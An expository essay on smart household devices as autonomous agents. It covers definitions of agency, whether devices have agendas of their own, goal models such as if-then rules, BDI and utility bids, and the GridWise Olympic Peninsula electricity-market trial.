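# Smart Objects as Autonomous Agents: Their Goals, Their Decisions and Their Authority

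## Smart objects and what they can do without us

A smart object is a physical thing that has sensors, a processor and a network connection, and that can act on its surroundings. Household examples include thermostats, door locks, car chargers and loudspeakers with voice assistants. Engineers treat such objects as part of the Internet of Things (IoT), the physical devices that exchange data with one another and with remote computers. Most of them run unattended for long stretches, switching on heating, bolting doors and drawing electricity. Those acts cost money and affect people who never asked for them, so it matters whose goals a device serves and how much weight the people around it should give its decisions.

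### From sensor to actuator

A sensor turns some feature of the surroundings into an electrical signal, and an actuator turns an electrical signal into a physical effect. The US standards institute NIST (2022) gives a thermometer and a motion detector as examples of sensors, and a speaker and a door lock as examples of actuators. A processor running a program connects the two. In a thermostat, the sensor reads, say, 18.4 degrees. The program compares that figure with a target of 19 and closes a switch to start the heating because the room is too cold. A minute later, the sensor takes another reading. This loop runs without a person and, in the simplest thermostats, without a network.

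The thermostat sends its readings over the home's Wi-Fi to a server that the maker runs, and the server sends back a target temperature that the owner has typed into a phone app, or a new version of the program. NIST calls this remote part the "backend", for instance a cloud service that may store or process the device's data. Some devices make decisions themselves and only report to the backend, while others send it the signal and wait for an answer. A voice assistant usually does some of each. According to Amazon (2026), its newest Echo Dot speaker has a chip that detects conversation and filters out background noise, but remote servers typically work out what the user is asking for. So some devices keep working when the internet connection fails while others stop, and a maker can change how a device behaves years after selling it.

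NIST's definition of an IoT device requires only one sensor or actuator and one network interface, so a bathroom scale that uploads its readings would qualify. A smart object has to do more than report data, though how much more has changed over the years.

### Three types of smart object

In an early account, *Smart Objects as Building Blocks for the Internet of Things*, Kortuem, Kawsar and colleagues (2010) contrast smart objects with RFID tags, the simple radio labels that warehouses use to track goods. Tags depend on an extensive network of readers, whereas a smart object carries part of the program itself, so it can work on a construction site with no readers. The team fitted sensors, processors and short-range radios to chemical drums and road-mending tools. After many generations of prototypes, they found that the most useful designs fell into three types.

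An activity-aware object records what happens to it and adds up the results. The team's example is a rented construction tool that logs when, how long and how roughly workers use it, then calculates a price from the log. If somebody drops or overheats the tool, the program adds the likely repair cost to the price.

A policy-aware object also holds rules and checks events against them. The team built a chemical barrel that holds rules for its storage and warns workers when temperature, vibration or the distance to other barrels breaks one. Too much vibration over the years causes a painful hand disease, so the team also built vibrating tools that hold the legal exposure limits. Each tool sends its usage to a tag the worker wears, which alerts the worker when they pass the limit.

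A process-aware object holds a model of a whole job, with its steps in order. One example is a pavement breaker whose program tracks it from the depot to the van, to the road and back. The program moves to the next step when a condition is met. For instance, once the breaker is near a van and no longer near the depot, the program treats it as loaded. A small display then shows the worker the next step.

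Kortuem and colleagues present the types as design alternatives and deny that a more complex object is always better. By today's standards, none of these objects does much by itself. They log, warn and advise, and leave the rest to a worker, whereas a household smart lock moves its own bolt.

The chemical drums can also answer queries as a group that no single drum could answer alone. When several stand close together, each gives the others access to its rules, and a query passes from drum to drum until the group has an answer. For example, the drums can determine whether their combined volume exceeds a dangerous limit, which can happen even when every drum is within its own limit. The team admitted that the method did not address performance or security, and that they did not know how to combine more complex models, such as the pavement breaker's, in the same way.

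### Four properties of an agent

Computer scientists call a system an agent if it senses its environment and acts on it over time in pursuit of goals. People already used the word in different senses when Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) surveyed its uses in *Intelligent Agents*. They distinguished a stronger notion, which describes a machine in terms such as belief and intention, from a weak and less disputed one, which requires four properties.

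Autonomy means that the agent operates without the direct intervention of humans or others and has "some kind of control over their actions and internal state". A door lock that locks itself at eleven every night, whether or not anyone is at home, has autonomy in this sense. Reactivity means that the agent perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes in it, as a thermostat does when it cuts the heating after somebody opens a window. Pro-activeness means that the agent also takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal. If an owner tells a car charger to have the battery full by seven, and the charger waits until electricity is cheaper after midnight, it starts because of the goal and the time rather than an event in the garage. Social ability means that the agent interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of agent-communication language. A voice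 assistant that sends the thermostat a new target temperature has this ability in a limited form, since the whole exchange may consist of one number.

All four properties come in degrees, and a software change can add or remove them. A thermostat that heats only once the room is cold is only reactive, but one that starts at five so that the house is warm by seven is also pro-active. Ko and Jin (2026) apply the same list to furniture and phones in *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* They imagine a bed that judges whether disturbed sleep points to a health problem, a lamp that adjusts its light for a tired person, a phone that suggests a break before its user's mood declines, and a bed that gets the phone to delay the morning alarm. They call things with all four properties "agentic objects".

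### Home assistants and agentic devices in late 2026

Amazon and Google are both rebuilding their voice assistants around large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that can interpret requests nobody scripted in advance. Amazon's version, Alexa+, opened to all US Prime subscribers in February 2026 after a year of testing, according to MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Now Free for All U.S. Prime Members* (2026). It runs on models from Amazon and the AI company Anthropic, and it can order a meal, book a repair and control devices in the home. Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* says it can carry out tasks in the background, but also reports that early users complained of inconsistency and delay. In October Amazon claimed "hundreds of millions" of customers for the new Alexa. The new Echo Dot contains a hub that connects it directly to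 lights, locks and thermostats.

Google (2025) announced its counterpart, Gemini for Home, in October 2025. Grush (2026) switched his own house over while it was still in early access and described mixed results in *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*. Google's own speakers worked fairly well, but one cheap smart plug stopped responding altogether and another maker's display stayed on the old assistant. The switch covers the whole household account and nobody can reverse it. Owners can't put it off indefinitely either, because Google will retire the old assistant on home devices on 2 August 2027, according to *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (Schenck, 2026). Fakti.bg's *Google to discontinue its apps for home devices* adds that people who have not switched by then will be unable to use their speakers. Reliability is improving, and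 *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reported in November that quicker handling of common household commands had reached everyone. The Dutch site Android Planet, in *De Google Assistent verdwijnt nu echt van je Google-speaker*, still found the new assistant slower than the old one at simple tasks, but noted that it now asks for clarification where it used to guess.

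In *Agentic IoT*, Sevinç, Türkoğlu and Kök (2026) propose an architecture in which every level of a system would run the same loop of perceiving, reasoning, planning, acting and learning. They expect the loop to take milliseconds for a program on the device, seconds for one on a nearby server that coordinates several devices, and perhaps hours for one in the cloud that plans for the whole system. Data would travel up through these levels, and goals and commands would travel down. In *Internet of Agents*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out that most of the research behind such plans simulated agents on a single machine, inside one closed framework, whereas real devices belong to different parties and sit in different places.

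### A household on one evening

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that share an environment and affect one another's results. The chemical drums were an easy case because they all had the same job of keeping the store safe. Ko and Jin argue that the four properties are necessary but not sufficient for objects to work as a group. In one of their scenarios, five objects monitor a fourteen-year-old boy who may be depressed. The phone's data suggest with 90 per cent confidence that he is merely socialising in a different way, while the bed's data suggest with equal confidence that something is wrong. Platform terms and health-data restrictions prevent the two from exchanging their evidence. The other three objects split, and the vote stays tied for days at two against two, with one abstention. The scenario is a design fiction, so it is not evidence of how often such ties would happen,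 but it does show that the four properties provide no way to break one.

The same difficulty arises in a more ordinary household, such as one with four devices, each from a different maker and with its own cloud service.

| Device | What it senses | What it can change | Its setting this evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature | The heat pump | 19 degrees |
| Car charger | Battery level, power drawn | Power to the car | 21 kilowatt-hours by ten o'clock |
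| Door lock | Whether the door is shut, codes typed on a keypad | The bolt | Bolt the door whenever it closes |
| Voice assistant | Speech | The other devices, by sending them requests | Take requests from any voice |

The owner chose these settings. A guest is staying for the week. The electricity company charges the owner less and in return may limit the power the house draws on winter evenings.

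At six the owner comes home, plugs in the car for a ten o'clock drive to the airport, and walks to a restaurant. The electricity company limits heating and charging to a combined 5 kilowatts until nine. The charger alone could use 7, and the heat pump uses 3 when it runs. Just after six the guest, who is cold, asks the voice assistant for 22 degrees. The assistant passes on the request, the thermostat accepts it, and the heat pump runs continuously. That leaves the charger 2 kilowatts for three hours and its full 7 for the last hour. The car receives 13 kilowatt-hours by ten, but the drive needs 21. With the heat pump off, the charger could have used all 5 kilowatts until nine, and the car would have received 22 kilowatt-hours.

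Even if the house had been left cold, the car would not have had enough charge for the trip. The charger's maker has scheduled a software update for nine o'clock that takes the charger out of service for twenty minutes. At 7 kilowatts, the car loses a little over 2 kilowatt-hours of charging, which is more than the whole margin.

The guest goes out at eight to buy bread, and the lock bolts the door behind them. The guest has no code, so they call through the letterbox to the voice assistant, which sends the lock a request to open. The door stays locked because the lock's maker requires a spoken PIN for any voice request to open a door, and only the owner has it. The heat pump keeps warming the empty house until nine, using power that the car needs.

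Wooldridge and Jennings mention an assumption some researchers made about agents, called benevolence, which holds that agents have no conflicting goals and so each will always try to do what others ask. The assumption fails here, although no device has malfunctioned, because the devices serve several principals. A principal is a party in whose name someone or something makes a statement or request. When a person has delegated a task to a device, the principal is the party for whom the device acts. The guest is the principal behind the request for 22 degrees, and the charger acts for the owner. The electricity company sets the limit on power, and the update and the PIN rule come from two makers who have never seen the house.

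A device's agenda is the set of goals its behaviour serves, whoever set them. Its authority is its standing to determine, by what it says or decides, what others may or must do. The charger and the thermostat both had agendas that evening, but nobody had settled whether a guest's choice of 22 degrees should count for more than an owner's drive to the airport.

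## What it means for a device to have its own agenda

By the mid-1990s, programmers were calling many kinds of software "agents", and colleagues kept asking how an agent differed from any other program. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) answered with a definition that requires an autonomous agent to act "in pursuit of its own agenda". Researchers disagree about whether a machine that someone else designed can meet that condition.

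### Franklin and Graesser's definition

Franklin and Graesser started by comparing ten existing definitions of an agent. A leading textbook defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it. Franklin and Graesser objected that every program is an agent under this definition if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. Another definition, by engineers at Apple, already mentioned agents with "their own agendas".

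The definitions drew on two everyday uses of the word "agent", someone who acts and someone who acts in another's place with permission, as an estate agent does. Franklin and Graesser set out to define the first use because it includes the second. Their definition therefore does not require permission, so a door lock that a burglar has reprogrammed is as much an agent as one that obeys its owner.

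A thermostat illustrates each part of the definition of an autonomous agent. Such an agent is a system "situated within and a part of an environment", as a thermostat is in the room it heats. It must sense that environment and act on it without anyone feeding it input or interpreting its output. It must do so over time, which excludes a program that runs once and stops. It must pursue its own agenda, which for the thermostat is to keep the room near 19 degrees. Finally, its actions must affect what it senses later, as when the thermostat closes its switch, the room warms up and the next reading is higher.

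Franklin and Graesser accept that their definition makes a thermostat an agent, and remark that definitions give strange results at their extremes. They place the thermostat at the bottom of a scale of agents, with one or two senses and a single action, and humans at the top, with many senses and conflicting drives.

A payroll program is not an agent, for two reasons. The payments it produces don't normally affect the hours worked that it reads next time, and it does nothing between runs. The same reasoning excludes a spell checker that a writer runs at the end of a document. One that corrects each word as it is typed "might well be an agent", although both do the same task. By this standard, a bathroom scale that uploads its readings is not an agent either, unless one counts its effect on later readings when the owner sees the figures and eats less.

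Whether something is an agent also depends on where it is. A robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark, because it can't sense anything there. A doorbell camera without night vision would likewise stop being an agent at night. But a system can still be autonomous when its actions are restricted. Franklin and Graesser give the example of a person in jail or in a lift, who has lost some freedom of movement. Similarly, when the electricity company capped the household's power at 5 kilowatts, the charger kept its agenda but made slower progress.

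### The objection that the goals are somebody else's

The main objection to all this concerns the word "own", and it runs as follows:

1. An agenda is a device's own only if it originates in the device.
2. Every goal that a device pursues originates outside it. A designer built it in, an owner typed it, or the program derived it from such goals by a rule that somebody wrote.
3. Therefore no device has an agenda of its own.

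The second premise is quite plausible. In *Smart technologies* (2020), Hildebrandt, a legal scholar, observes that smart machines seem to be independent only in how they achieve the goals people set for them, even if they develop subgoals. The car charger fits this description, since the owner chose "full by seven" and the program worked out "start after midnight". A thermostat that learns from its household is a harder case because it may settle on a temperature that nobody entered. But its maker decided what it should learn from and what would count as a good guess, so a defender of the premise can still trace the new target to someone outside the device.

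Franklin and Graesser reject the first premise. They count an agenda as an agent's own whether it comes from evolved drives, as in humans and animals, or from goals that another agent designed into it. The comparison with animals makes this persuasive. Nobody chose to be capable of hunger, yet a hungry person's search for food is plainly that person's own. People can think about their hunger and decide to fast, while a thermostat can't reconsider its 19-degree target, but this difference concerns what a system can do with its goals rather than where they came from, so it doesn't support the first premise.

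This reply leaves "own" with very little meaning. The charger's goal belongs to it only in the sense that the charger stores the goal and acts on it unaided.

*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines three tiers. An object is anything with a set of features and a set of actions it can perform. An object becomes an agent when it has a goal, meaning a state of affairs to be achieved, or when somebody ascribes one to it. An autonomous agent also has motivations, which are desires or preferences that can generate goals. Greed, for example, may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. Formally, the tiers differ only in which sets must be non-empty. An agent must have goals ≠ ∅, and an autonomous agent must also have motivations ≠ ∅.

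Luck and d'Inverno count something as an agent if it acts for someone, which is the sense of the word that Franklin and Graesser set aside. One odd result is that a coffee cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee, but only an object when it serves no purpose. A waiter who sees a half-full cup of tea may regard it as an agent storing a customer's drink, or as an object to clear away if he thinks nobody wants it.

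Luck and d'Inverno think a robot, unlike a cup, could generate its own goals. Their example is a factory robot with motivations they call achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Normally it generates the goal of fitting tyres to cars. When its power runs low, it replaces that goal with recharging, and when it is about to overheat, it generates the goal of pausing. They call this robot autonomous because it generates its goals in response to its surroundings, without anyone imposing them.

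But an engineer would have to write the robot's "hunger", presumably as a rule about battery levels, and the objector can then repeat the argument with "motivation" in place of "goal". Luck and d'Inverno introduced motivations to stop a regress in which every agent takes its goals from another and the goals never have a source. But a chain of borrowed goals can end with a person, as it does in their own example of a programmer and a program. *Autonomy*, their later and shorter paper, even describes choosing an agent's motivations as a way for designers to constrain and guide it. There is still a useful engineering distinction between the tyre-fitting robot, which can drop one goal for another without waiting for instructions, and a charger with a single fixed target, which can't.

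The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi is interested in how an agent can serve somebody else and still have an agenda of its own. The answer in his lecture *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011) is that it adopts the other's goal for a reason of its own. X adopts Y's goal when X believes that Y has the goal and comes to have it because of that belief. Castelfranchi writes this as:

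Goal-adopt(x, y, p) = R-Goal(x, p, Bel(x, Goal(y, p)))

Here p is the state of affairs that Y wants, and R-Goal marks a goal that depends on a belief. X pursues p only as long as X believes that Y wants it.

X also needs a motive to adopt Y's goal. The motive can be altruistic, though Castelfranchi thinks that is rare. More often X expects something in return, like Adam Smith's butcher, who provides dinner out of self-interest. Or X and Y may need each other to reach a goal they share. An agent can therefore act on its own motives without being selfish. His earlier paper, *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, lists "self-interested goal adoption" among the things that give an agent control over its goals. If someone writes a goal into the agent from outside, the agent hasn't adopted it, because it had no choice.

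By this standard, the thermostat never adopted the guest's goal. The voice assistant's message just changed the target temperature, and the thermostat had no grounds to refuse. A thermostat that held the target at 22 degrees only while a guest was there and wanted it would have dropped that target when the guest went out at eight, leaving up to 3 kilowatt-hours more for the car.

An engineer could build such a thermostat, perhaps by giving it the standing aim of keeping people comfortable at a moderate cost and programming it to accept or refuse each request according to that aim. Castelfranchi lists both engineered and evolved motives among the possible origins of goals. However, in a commentary published in Duch, Tan and Franklin's *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (2012), he reserves "goal autonomy" for a system that follows its own internal motives and is "not just programmed from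 outside". The thermostat falls somewhere in between, since its maker programmed it but gave it grounds for refusing requests.

The objection that devices do not create their agendas from nothing is correct, but it also applies to people. It is more useful to ask which goals a device's behaviour serves and, separately, who set those goals.

### Whether the agenda is in the device or in the observer

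One way to find out which goals a device serves is to look inside it. Castelfranchi distinguishes goal-directed behaviour, in which the system contains a representation of its goal, from behaviour that merely serves an end. A thermostat's stored target is such a representation, while a motion-activated porch light has none, even though it reliably lights people's way. But looking inside doesn't always reveal the goal. Luck and d'Inverno allow a goal to be implicit in how a machine is built, and in a large neural network nobody can point to the line of code that holds the goal. Many researchers have therefore looked instead at how an observer explains what the machine does.

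John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in 1979 that even a thermostat can have beliefs, namely that the room is too cold, too hot or about right. He considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so conveys the same information as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat helps little, because anybody can learn how the switch works. It helps most with systems whose inner workings we know least about.

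The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this kind of explanation the intentional stance. The observer treats a thing as if it were a rational agent that chooses its actions based on its beliefs and desires. Under the physical stance, the observer predicts what the thing will do from its construction and the laws of physics. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses three of Dennett's examples to show when each stance is useful. Someone who thinks that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so physics is simpler. For a computer that plays the board game Go, a mechanical description would be a vast list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the target" are about equally simple.

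Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. The observer records a system's inputs and outputs and considers two families of explanation. One consists of goals, each of which predicts the outputs that would best achieve it, with some allowance for mistakes. The other consists of input-output rules, each of which predicts a response to a given situation without mentioning any goal. If both families start with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives:

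P(agent | behaviour) = M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>g</sub> + M<sub>d</sub>)

M<sub>g</sub> is a weighted average of the probability of the observed behaviour under each goal, and M<sub>d</sub> is the same average for the rules. One good explanation among many bad ones therefore raises either average only a little.

Suppose a car charger can start at ten o'clock, midnight, two or four. The observer considers two explanations, the rule "start at midnight" and the goal "pay the lowest price". Both allow for a lapse one night in ten, when the charger is equally likely to start at any of the other three times, so each of those has a probability of about 0.033.

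| Night | Cheapest slot | Slot the charger used | Probability under the rule | Probability under the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Midnight | Midnight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Midnight | Midnight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Midnight | Midnight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Two o'clock | Two o'clock | 0.033 | 0.9 |

After three nights, the charger's behaviour has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 under both explanations, so the chance that the charger is an agent is still 50 per cent. On the fourth night the price changes and the charger's behaviour changes with it. The probability falls to 0.024 under the rule and 0.656 under the goal, so the chance that the charger is an agent rises to 0.656 / (0.656 + 0.024), or about 96 per cent.

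Suppose the observer thinks of another rule, "start in the slot with the lowest figure in the price list". This rule does not refer to a goal, but it predicts all four nights as well as the goal does. If the two rules have equal weight, M<sub>d</sub> rises to 0.340 and the probability of an agent falls to 66 per cent, although the charger has done nothing new. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the observer and call their probability subjective. In the most general version of the method, the observer considers every rule that a computer could follow and gives shorter rules more weight. Those rules include programs that work out what a goal-seeker would do, so an input-output description is never much worse than a goal. Orseau and colleagues suggest limiting this problem by also penalising rules that take a long time to compute.

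The experiments used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the candidate goals. The candidate rules could depend only on the triangle's last move and the square in front of it, which still allowed about 10<sup>14</sup> rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, or turned whenever it met a wall, the rules were by far the better explanation. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the goals were favoured by more than 900 to one. The goals were also favoured when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, a trip that needed only 36, because the balloon was so hard to reach that no simple rule would have led the triangle there. One hundred random moves fitted neither explanation well, and the rules were slightly favoured, at 92 per cent.

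In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The method rated the triangle as a rule-follower when it assumed a single goal throughout, but as almost certainly an agent when it allowed for occasional changes of goal. Judging a household device requires the same allowance, because people change its target, as the guest did with the thermostat.

The grid is a highly simplified setting, and Orseau and colleagues did not check whether people would judge the same paths in the same way. An experimenter could also steer the triangle along any path, so the goal that the calculation detected could be entirely the experimenter's. A smart object's behaviour can therefore be evidence of a goal without showing whose goal it is. If the charger had begun to serve the electricity company's interests instead of the owner's, its starting times might have looked just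 the same, as long as cheap hours suited them both.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses a criterion from Kenton and colleagues that depends less on which explanations the observer considers. It defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if it were aware that its actions had different effects. Suppose an installer connects a thermostat's switch to a cooling unit by mistake. In a cold room, an ordinary thermostat keeps closing the switch, and the room gets colder. A thermostat that had learned that the switch now runs the cooling unit would stop. The ordinary thermostat therefore fails this test, though it passes Franklin and Graesser's.

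A device's agenda depends partly on the device and partly on the observer. The observer chooses which explanations to compare, and the charger's behaviour determines which one predicts best. An observer who can also change the prices or swap the wires learns more than one who only watches.

### Competing definitions and levels of smartness

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, complains that "agent" now covers too much. Two papers at the same conference had "agents" in their titles. In one, the agents were language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and in the other they were programs that learned by trial and error to play games such as hide and seek. Wooldridge and Jennings had warned thirty years earlier that "agent" might become a "noise term".

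Bent proposes three minimum requirements for a system to count as an agent. It must change its environment in lasting, observable ways. It must plan in several steps towards goals that adapt to circumstances, which excludes systems that only react or that optimise a fixed target. It must also keep some record of the state of its environment between interactions. Systems that meet these requirements can score higher or lower on five dimensions, including autonomy and the ability to learn.

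Bent's requirements are clear enough to apply to thermostats and payroll programs, though Bent discusses neither, and they give very different results from the two older definitions.

| Case | Franklin and Graesser | Luck and d'Inverno | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup holding someone's coffee | Not an agent | Agent | Not an agent |
| Payroll program | Not an agent | Agent | Not an agent |
| Simple thermostat | Agent | Agent | Not an agent |
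| Charger that plans around prices | Agent | Agent | Unclear |
| Robot that switches between fitting tyres and recharging | Agent | Autonomous agent | Agent |

The charger is a borderline case because it plans ahead and tracks the battery but works towards a fixed target. Bent's stricter standard suits people who test language models, who need to know that they are all testing the same kind of thing. It suits the study of smart objects less well, because it excludes a lock that only reacts to a closing door, even though such a lock can still shut a guest out.

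Hildebrandt distinguishes three levels of smartness, based on how far a system can respond to its environment without human intervention. First-level systems follow rules written in advance. A simple thermostat is one example. It has "a minimal type of agency", though Hildebrandt notes that nobody would call it smart, because it doesn't learn. Second-level systems use machine learning to get better at a specified task, as a thermostat does when it adapts to the way people set it. The third level consists of multi-agent systems, which as a whole behave in ways that nobody programmed into any single agent.

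Hildebrandt regards a smart home at this third level as an environment rather than an agent. In the household with the guest, for example, each device had an agenda but the house as a whole did not, and no device or person was aiming for a half-charged car. A learning thermostat raises a different difficulty, because its agenda may serve more than one party. Hildebrandt asks "smart for whom?" of any device sold as smart, and she points out that the profile a thermostat builds of the people it heats may suit them or may suit those who profit from the data.

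## How a device's goals are modelled and turned into decisions

If an owner wants a comfortable house at a reasonable cost, somebody has to turn that wish into a form that a thermostat's program can use, and some of the wish is lost in the process. How much is lost depends on the form, which can be fixed rules, a stored list of goals, a maximum price for the thermostat to pay, or a language model's interpretation of what the owner said.

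### If-then rules

A simple thermostat needs two rules: it starts the heat pump when the room cools to 18.5 degrees and stops it when the room warms to 19.5. *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) describes such a thermostat as a machine with two modes, on and off, that switches when the temperature reaches a minimum or a maximum. The gap between the two temperatures prevents the heat pump from starting and stopping every few seconds. The gap also requires the program to store the current mode, because at 19 degrees the heat pump should stay on if the room is warming and off if it is cooling.

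Neither rule contains a goal. The engineer had one in mind and worked out which responses would achieve it. Sifakis explains how a computer can do this work in advance. The engineer lists the states that the room can be in and marks some as bad and one as the target. The thermostat controls some of the changes between states, such as switching on the heating, but not others, such as somebody opening a window. The computer then searches for a group of states that contains no bad ones. Outside events must not be able to move the room out of this group, and the thermostat must still be able to reach the target from any state in it. The rules are the actions that keep the room inside the group.

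Suppose the pipes may freeze if the room falls below 5 degrees, and an open window can cool the room by 4 degrees before the heat pump catches up. The rule must then start the heating at 9 degrees or above. Although 8 degrees does no harm in itself, waiting until then is unsafe because the room could fall to 4 degrees.

Rules like these are fast, and anyone can read them and predict what the device will do. But they become harder to manage as the number of situations grows. The owner may want the heating off while a window is open, unless the pipes are at risk, and lower when nobody is home, unless a guest is staying. Five yes-or-no conditions produce 32 combinations, and rules on separate devices can undo each other's effects. Sifakis points out that a realistic environment usually has too many states to work out every response beforehand, so a program has to plan a limited number of steps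 ahead while it runs.

A thermostat that only follows rules also cannot detect that it is failing. If the heat pump breaks down, the program will call for heat all night, because the room stays too cold and the rule for a cold room is to start heating. To detect the failure, the program would need a record of its goal.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model supplies that record. It is the best-known version of the stronger notion of an agent that Wooldridge and Jennings mentioned, which describes a machine in mental terms. In this model, a belief is stored information about the surroundings, which may be wrong. A desire is a state of affairs that the program would bring about if it could, and desires may conflict. An intention is a goal or plan that the program has committed to.

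Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, who did much to turn the model into working software in the 1990s, described a loop that a BDI program repeats while it runs. A thermostat, for example, might have two desires: to have the house at 19 degrees when somebody is home and to spend little. At four o'clock the house is empty and at 16 degrees, and the owner's phone reports that she will be back at six.

1. The program lists its options by comparing recent events with its stock of plans. Two plans fit the owner's return: start heating at five, or start when she walks in.
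2. It deliberates, which means choosing among the options. It picks the five o'clock start because its designer ranked comfort above cost.
3. It adds the chosen plan to its intentions.
4. It carries out the next step of an intention. At five o'clock, that means closing the switch.
5. It collects new events, such as a reading of 17.5 degrees, and updates its beliefs.
6. It drops any intention that has succeeded or become impossible, and returns to the first step.

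This thermostat can detect a broken heat pump. If the room is still at 16 degrees at half past five, the plan isn't working, so the program can drop it and try an electric heater or message the owner.

Intentions save computation because the program doesn't have to reopen every decision whenever a reading arrives, but they make it slower to respond to new information. Suppose the owner calls at half past five to say that she'll be out until nine. The plan to have the house warm by six can still succeed, so a program that drops a plan only once it has succeeded or become impossible will go on heating an empty house. A program that reconsiders everything after each reading would avoid this, but it would deliberate constantly and might keep switching between plans without finishing any. The designer has to decide how readily the program should reconsider its plans, and the best choice depends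 on how quickly things change in that home.

*SMASH* (Rahimi, Trentin and colleagues, 2021), a more elaborate design for smart homes, adds a layer of human values above the goals. The user ranks up to 19 values, taken from a psychological theory, in order of importance, and might put personal security above pleasure, for example. Rules can reorder the list when circumstances change, such as by moving security to the top at night.

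The next layer chooses goals. Each goal has a status, such as waiting, active, failed or dropped, and a source, which is either "user" or "self". The source is "self" when the program activated the goal in response to its surroundings, without a request. A third layer passes the active goals to a planning program, along with a list of possible actions, the conditions each one requires and what each one changes. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal, and marks the goal as failed if it finds none. The last layer breaks each action down into commands that the devices accept.

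Values act as a filter at every stage. Engineers write rules about whether a goal, an action or a command helps or harms a value in a given situation, and the program deletes any goal that harms a value on the user's list. The ranking of values only determines the order of the remaining goals. If the list includes protecting nature and a rule classes heating as harmful to nature, the program deletes the goal of warming the house, even when nature is last on the list and warmth would serve the value at the top. An engineer can prevent this by narrowing the rule, or by adding another that removes nature from the list in cold weather, but then the engineer is again writing many exceptions. Rahimi and colleagues tested the design on one smart-home scenario as a proof of concept. The test showed that the program responds in time, but it did not measure how often the values would block something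 the household wanted.

### A bid in an electricity market

Most owners would accept doing slightly worse on one goal to do much better on another. A utility function represents these trade-offs by giving each outcome a number, and the program chooses the action whose outcome has the highest number. A thermostat could subtract points for each degree away from the owner's preferred temperature and for each cent of energy cost.

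In a market, the thermostat can express the same trade-off as a bid, the highest price at which it will buy electricity now. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) describes each piece of equipment in such a market as having a "self-interested" agent that tends to maximise its own benefit. An occupant's settings and an engineer's formula define that benefit, so it is the device's own only in the limited sense that Franklin and Graesser allowed.

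The laboratory tried this out in people's homes in its GridWise Olympic Peninsula trial. Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues (2007), in *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects*, give the formula. For a room that is warmer than the occupant would like, it is:

bid = average price + k × σ × (current − desired) / (maximum − desired)

The average price is taken over the last 24 hours, and σ is the standard deviation of the price over the same period, which measures how much the price has varied. The three temperatures are the room's current temperature, the temperature the occupant wants and the highest temperature the occupant will tolerate. The number k sets how strongly the bid responds to discomfort.

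Suppose that on a summer afternoon electricity has averaged 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a standard deviation of 2 cents. The occupant wants 22 degrees and will tolerate up to 26, k is 2, and the room is at 24. The room is halfway from the desired temperature to the maximum, so the bid is 10 + 2 × 2 × (2 / 4) = 12 cents. The air conditioner runs if the market settles at 11 cents. At 13 cents it stays off, the room warms up and the next bid is higher.

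Once the market has set a price, the thermostat uses the formula in reverse to work out a new target:

new target = desired + (market price − average price) × (maximum − desired) / (k × σ)

At 11 cents the new target is 22 + 1 × 4 / 4 = 23 degrees. The room is warmer than that, so cooling starts. At 13 cents the target is 25 degrees, and the room is already cooler. The thermostat still follows its ordinary if-then rules for switching on and off, but the bid changes the target temperature those rules use.

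Occupants chose from a list of settings with names such as "maximum economy" and "balanced comfort", each of which stood for a value of k and a temperature limit, but they never saw k itself. For the same room at 24 degrees, a k of 1 gives a bid of 11 cents and a k of 3 gives 13 cents. If the market price is 12 cents, the household with a k of 1 waits, while the household with a k of 3 cools its room.

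The formula compares prices only with recent ones. If the price averages 10 cents one day with a standard deviation of 0.2 cents, a price of 10.4 cents raises the target to 26 degrees, and the occupants sit in a hot room to save less than a cent an hour on an air conditioner that draws 2 kilowatts. If electricity instead costs about 40 cents all day, the thermostat keeps the room at 22 degrees, because the average is also 40 cents. Hammerstrom and colleagues wanted the bids to adapt in this way so that one formula would work wherever prices were high or low. They also observed that the thermostats became more sensitive to small price changes on days when the price was steady. An occupant with a fixed budget in dollars cannot express it through this formula.

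### The Olympic Peninsula trial

The trial ran from April 2006 to March 2007, mostly around two small towns in Washington State, where the power lines might soon have been unable to meet demand in very cold weather. Hammerstrom and colleagues hoped for 200 homes and signed up 112. They picked a control group at random and divided the other homes among three electricity contracts, giving people their first or second choice where they could. The first contract charged a fixed 8.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. The time-of-use contract charged about 4 cents for most of the day and 12 cents at the morning and evening peaks, with slightly different rates in summer. Under the real-time contract, the price changed every five minutes. Only the thermostats on this contract, in about 30 homes, placed bids.

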